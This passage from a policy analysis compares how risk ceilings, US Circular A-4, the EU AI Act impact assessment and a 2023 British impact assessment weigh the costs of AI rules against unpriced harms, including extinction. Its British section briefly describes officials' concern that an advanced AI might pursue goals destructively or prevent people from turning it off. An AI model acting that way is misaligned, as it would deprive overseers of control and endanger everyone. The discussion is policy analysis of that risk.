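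The ceiling alone also guarantees little, because a company could stay just under it for all 30 months and still leave a 77.2 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. Gan notes that a budget for the total hazard would limit the probability directly. The model assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the danger, both of which are doubtful.

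### Whether a ceiling avoids valuing a catastrophe

In the four-option example, each possible ceiling leads to the same choice as a welfare ranking that assumes a particular range of losses from a catastrophe, so choosing a ceiling implies a judgment about how bad a catastrophe would be, even if the government never states one.

| Ceiling | Cheapest option that complies | Losses for which the welfare ranking agrees |
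|---|---|---|
| 2% or higher | No new rule | Below 125 |
| 1.6% to just under 2% | Audits | 125 to 583 |
| 1% to just under 1.6% | Licence | 583 to 2,000 |
| 0.6% to just under 1% | Pause | Above 2,000 |

A government that sets the ceiling at 1 percent acts as if the loss from a catastrophe would be at most 2,000, or twenty years' output. The estimate that counted the deaths of the whole population was 11,500. Officials might set the ceiling at 1 percent without noticing that it implies the smaller figure, which they would never publish.

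Someone who believes that people have a right not to face more than a certain risk can reasonably reject this translation. If every rule cost ten times as much, a 1 percent ceiling would still select the licence, while a welfare ranking would select it only for losses between about 5,800 and 20,000. A defender of the right would keep the ceiling anyway, because it was never based on cost. But a ceiling that moves with the cost of complying can't be defended this way. The AI Futures Project would set its threshold at what the country could achieve without losing its lead, and might relax it if China sped up. This trades risk against national advantage, and the public should be able to see how much risk is being accepted for how much advantage.

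A ceiling also doesn't rank the policies that comply with it. Gan reports risk and lost services without combining them into one number. At the assumed productivity, the policy that gives up the fewest services loses 4.1 percent of them over five years and leaves an 8 percent risk. Putting all spare computing power into safety research loses 13 percent and leaves a 2 percent risk. The safer policy therefore gives up another 8.9 percent of services to remove 6 percentage points of risk. That is worthwhile if an irreversible loss of human control over AI would be more than about one and a half times as bad as losing five years of AI services.

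## How governments have compared options for AI rules

Governments comparing rules for AI have estimated the cost to businesses in money but mostly described the harm in words. Critics suspect that this counts against strict rules, because a figure in pounds or euros seems more solid than a harm rated "high".

### The American method

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for regulatory analysis, tells federal agencies to set out several alternatives, estimate the benefits and costs of each, and look for the one with the largest net benefits. When agencies can't put a dollar value on effects that are likely to be important, the 2003 text recommends a break-even calculation. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of a later draft, calls the circular a durable framework that has served six presidential administrations.

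The Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. As Febrizio, Hay and Xie explain in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025), the Office warned in the new text that a calculation that omits important effects may not reliably identify the alternative with the largest net benefit. Agencies therefore had to prominently display a table of the effects they had not valued in money. They did not have to analyse every combination of provisions, which is often impractical. The Office also encouraged pilot projects, which would suit an AI rule that the government could repeal after a year's evidence.

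Some of the changes could have altered a ranking of AI rules. For example, agencies could count harm to people abroad in some cases. In the four-option example, the figure of 11,500 for extinction covers only the deaths of one country's population. The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8 billion people, so counting foreign lives at the same value would raise the figure to about 270,000. The pause would then rank above the licence if it left the risk 0.003 percentage points lower than the licence did, instead of the 0.07 points needed when only the country's own people count.

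Agencies could also weight gains and losses by income, using a utility curvature of 1.4, but they still had to publish unweighted totals. In the earlier example where one income group pays for the AI rules, 1.4 gives the same winners as 1.61.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, which still appears to be in force. But it left in place a similar revision of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programmes. Robinson notes this inconsistency in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The revised A-94 was still on OMB's published list of circulars in May 2026. The government might therefore use one set of instructions to judge a plan to hire more AI testers and another to judge a rule that makes companies pay for audits.

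Circular A-4 applies to rules that agencies write, not to bills in Congress, so a bill to license AI developers or pause their work could become law without anyone ranking it in this way.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options with a baseline of no new law.

| Option | What it would do |
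|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label for AI systems |
| 2 | Write separate rules for particular sectors |
| 3 | Set mandatory requirements for high-risk AI |
| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other AI to option 3 |
| 4 | Set mandatory requirements for all AI |

The Commission chose option 3+. Its officials judged the options against four objectives: safe AI that respects fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, effective enforcement and a single European market. They also considered efficiency, consistency with other laws and proportionality. Unlike ranking by net benefit, this method requires someone to decide how much each criterion matters.

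Officials settled many of the details of option 3 by argument. They considered checking high-risk systems before sale, after sale or both, and chose both because it dealt best with the problems they had identified. In a public consultation, 62 percent of respondents supported that combination, while 3 percent wanted only checks after sale. Officials rejected a label for lower-risk AI partly because it might be too complex and costly for small companies. They also rejected a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, arguing that most users of high-risk systems would already have to assess data protection. However, the final Act of 2024 requires some users to assess effects on fundamental rights.

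The main cost estimates came from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Centre for European Policy Studies and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the European Commission. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports the study's estimate of compliance costs as a share of total investment in AI. The *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, cites another estimate from the study, that compliance would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion in 2025.

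The study gives no comparable figure for the harm the Act would prevent. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, written for the British government, criticises it for calculating only compliance costs, which exclude effects such as higher prices for consumers, the loss of banned products and any change in public trust.

Officials sometimes estimate the benefits of a rule but not its costs. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, recalls that when the Commission assessed its data protection law, the GDPR, it calculated what companies would save by following one set of rules across Europe but not what they would spend to comply. Such an assessment makes regulation look less expensive than it is.

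None of the criteria for comparing the AI options was specific to catastrophic or irreversible harm, so a disaster could affect the comparison only as one way in which AI might be unsafe. Under the proposed Act, how hard an outcome was to reverse was one consideration in adding uses of AI to the high-risk list, but it was not a criterion for choosing between the options.

The final Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" are the part closest to the rules in the four-option example. Legislators added the systemic-risk rules during the negotiations, so the Commission did not compare them with alternatives in 2021.

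### Britain's four options

The British assessment shows more clearly how priced and unpriced effects entered the choice. In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology compared doing nothing with three ways to regulate AI. The lightest would give existing regulators advisory principles. The next would legally require regulators to consider those principles and would set up a central team to support them. The strictest would create a new AI regulator to enforce requirements copied from the draft EU Act. The table covers ten years, with amounts in millions of pounds.

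| Option | Priced costs | Priced benefits | Net value | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Advisory principles | 203 | 36 | −168 | low |
| Legal duty and central team | 387 | 36 | −351 | medium |
| New AI regulator | 7,567 | 57 | −7,510 | high |

Doing nothing ranks first on net value. The government preferred the legal duty and central team, which ranks third.

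All the priced benefits are extra profits for companies that sell AI. Officials assumed that either of the two lighter options would raise public trust in AI by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They treated 40 percent of that rise as a fall in the risk that buyers perceive. From research on online shopping, they took a figure of 0.12 for how strongly perceived risk affects people's intention to buy. They then assumed that sales would rise in proportion and that a tenth of the extra sales would be profit. For 2023 this gives

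0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

More data sharing would add another £0.1 million. None of these figures measures what people gain when an AI system does not injure them or treat them unfairly.

The department did try to price one harm, discrimination at work, which an earlier study had estimated to cost the British economy £127 billion. If AI caused 1 percent of this and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. Officials could not tell whether the study's estimate was yearly, because the study was no longer available online, and they left the benefit out of the totals. If the benefit is yearly, it comes to more than £800 million over ten years, and either of the two lighter options would beat doing nothing if it achieved this reduction. If the £100 million covers the whole period, doing nothing still has the highest net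 value.

The totals also leave out a possible gain from clearer rules. Officials suggested that better regulation might lead British businesses to spend another £2 billion to £4 billion a year on AI by 2025. Much of that spending would pay for labour and equipment, so it cannot all be counted as a welfare gain, but even a modest benefit from it could exceed the cost of the preferred option.

The priced costs are also poorly supported. More than half of the preferred option's cost is companies' spending on compliance. To estimate it, officials assumed that 80 percent of AI companies and 10 percent of other businesses using AI would take action. They also assumed that an AI company would spend a tenth of what EU-style rules would cost it, and that other businesses would spend half as much as an AI company. Officials wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside each of these assumptions.

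The department acknowledged these weaknesses. It wrote that nobody could yet estimate the effects accurately, published the assessment for consultation and planned a later version with better evidence. It also tested how the results changed with the number of businesses affected, the number of AI systems and the effect on trust. It could not do the same for the reduction in harm, because the ratings "low", "medium" and "high" did not stand for amounts.

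### How extinction entered the British assessment

British officials considered whether AI could cause human extinction. They discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could work in any field that requires human-level intelligence. Such a system might pursue a useful goal by destructive means or prevent people from turning it off. Since the victims would include people who had never bought or used it, market prices would not reflect their losses. The officials concluded that it would be "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate such risks.

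The risk of extinction was part of the argument for government action, but the main tables comparing the options left it out, so they did not show which option would reduce it most. The preferred option included a central team of about 50 people, costing £5.8 million a year, to monitor risks across the economy and look for new ones. A reader who took extinction seriously could reasonably count that team in the option's favour, although the department did not estimate how much it would reduce the risk.

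Pricing extinction could have affected the comparison even if the options differed only slightly in how much they reduced its chance. At £2 million per life, roughly the value British officials use, the deaths of 67 million people would cost £134 trillion. Before discounting, the preferred option would then justify the net cost of its priced effects if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 380,000. The new AI regulator has a net cost £7.2 billion higher, so to justify the difference it would need to lower the chance by about 1 in 19,000 more than the preferred option does.

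The new regulator would probably not have achieved even that. It would have concentrated on uses such as exam scoring and traffic management, because the EU draft it copied predated ChatGPT. The shortlist had no option aimed at the most capable models, such as a licence with a risk ceiling or a pause, so the government could not have chosen one even with a perfect estimate of the loss from extinction.

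The ten-year period would also have excluded a catastrophe in 2040, even if officials had known its cost and probability. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 would have avoided this, because it required agencies to look far enough ahead to include all important benefits and costs.

The department considered irreversibility, but mainly for businesses and laws. It noted that companies postpone investments they can't easily undo when they are unsure what the rules will be. It also preferred light measures that the government could adjust later, because strict rules might soon be out of date. Officials acknowledged that a new danger might appear some time before Parliament could legislate against it, but judged this acceptable.

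That judgment is reasonable for biased recruitment software, which a company can withdraw and whose victims can receive compensation. It is much harder to defend for a model that anyone can copy, or for extinction.

### Whether priced costs decide the choice

Opponents of a rule can use cost estimates to argue against it. Voss warned that a company might have to set up a quality management system from scratch before it could enter the market. By his figures, this would cost about €400,000, mostly a one-off expense, which is 40 percent of a year's profit for an average small or medium-sized European company. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), from the American think tank ITIF, warned that the Act would limit AI development and impose significant costs on businesses and consumers. Supporters of the Act could describe the harms it would prevent, but the Commission's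 supporting study did not include a total for those harms that they could compare with the costs.

Defenders of the official method can reply that unpriced benefits may still decide the choice, and the European and British decisions support them. On the EU study's compliance costs alone, the best option would have been no new law, but the Commission chose mandatory rules. The British government preferred an option with a priced net loss of £351 million to one with no loss. It also preferred the legal duty to the advisory principles, although the duty cost £184 million more and had the same priced benefits. The case for the extra spending rested entirely on unpriced effects, such as less harm and clearer rules.

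Costs stated in money do not automatically decide the choice, but they may still have too much influence when a stricter option is much more expensive. The new AI regulator had the best rating for reducing harm, and the department's objections to it included its large regulatory burden. Frontier Economics found that bans were the main regulatory tool for preventing harm from AI, but would reduce the value of the AI market much more than other measures. The strongest protection can therefore have a very large cost in money while its benefit is described only in a single word.

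The government may have been right to reject the new regulator. It would have brought £7.2 billion in extra net cost, deterred innovation and kept some harmless products off the market. Nobody can tell from the ratings whether the additional protection would have been worth these drawbacks. The department also warned that its ratings for unpriced costs could not be compared across categories, so a "high" cost of one kind might be smaller than a "low" cost of another.

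In the four-option example, the same format would omit the most important number, the size of the loss from a catastrophe. Audits would have a priced net value of −0.5 and a "low" reduction in risk, the licence −4 and "medium", and the pause −12 and "high". These entries would be the same whether a catastrophe meant five years' lost output or the death of the whole population, even though audits rank first in the first case and the pause in the second. An official who saw only these entries could choose well only by privately guessing the size of the loss.

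The British department could have made its judgment easier to check by publishing the break-even figure of £7.2 billion, which takes one subtraction to calculate. Ministers who rejected the new regulator would then have had to argue that the additional harm it would prevent, after allowing for its other unpriced effects, was worth less than about £11 per person a year.
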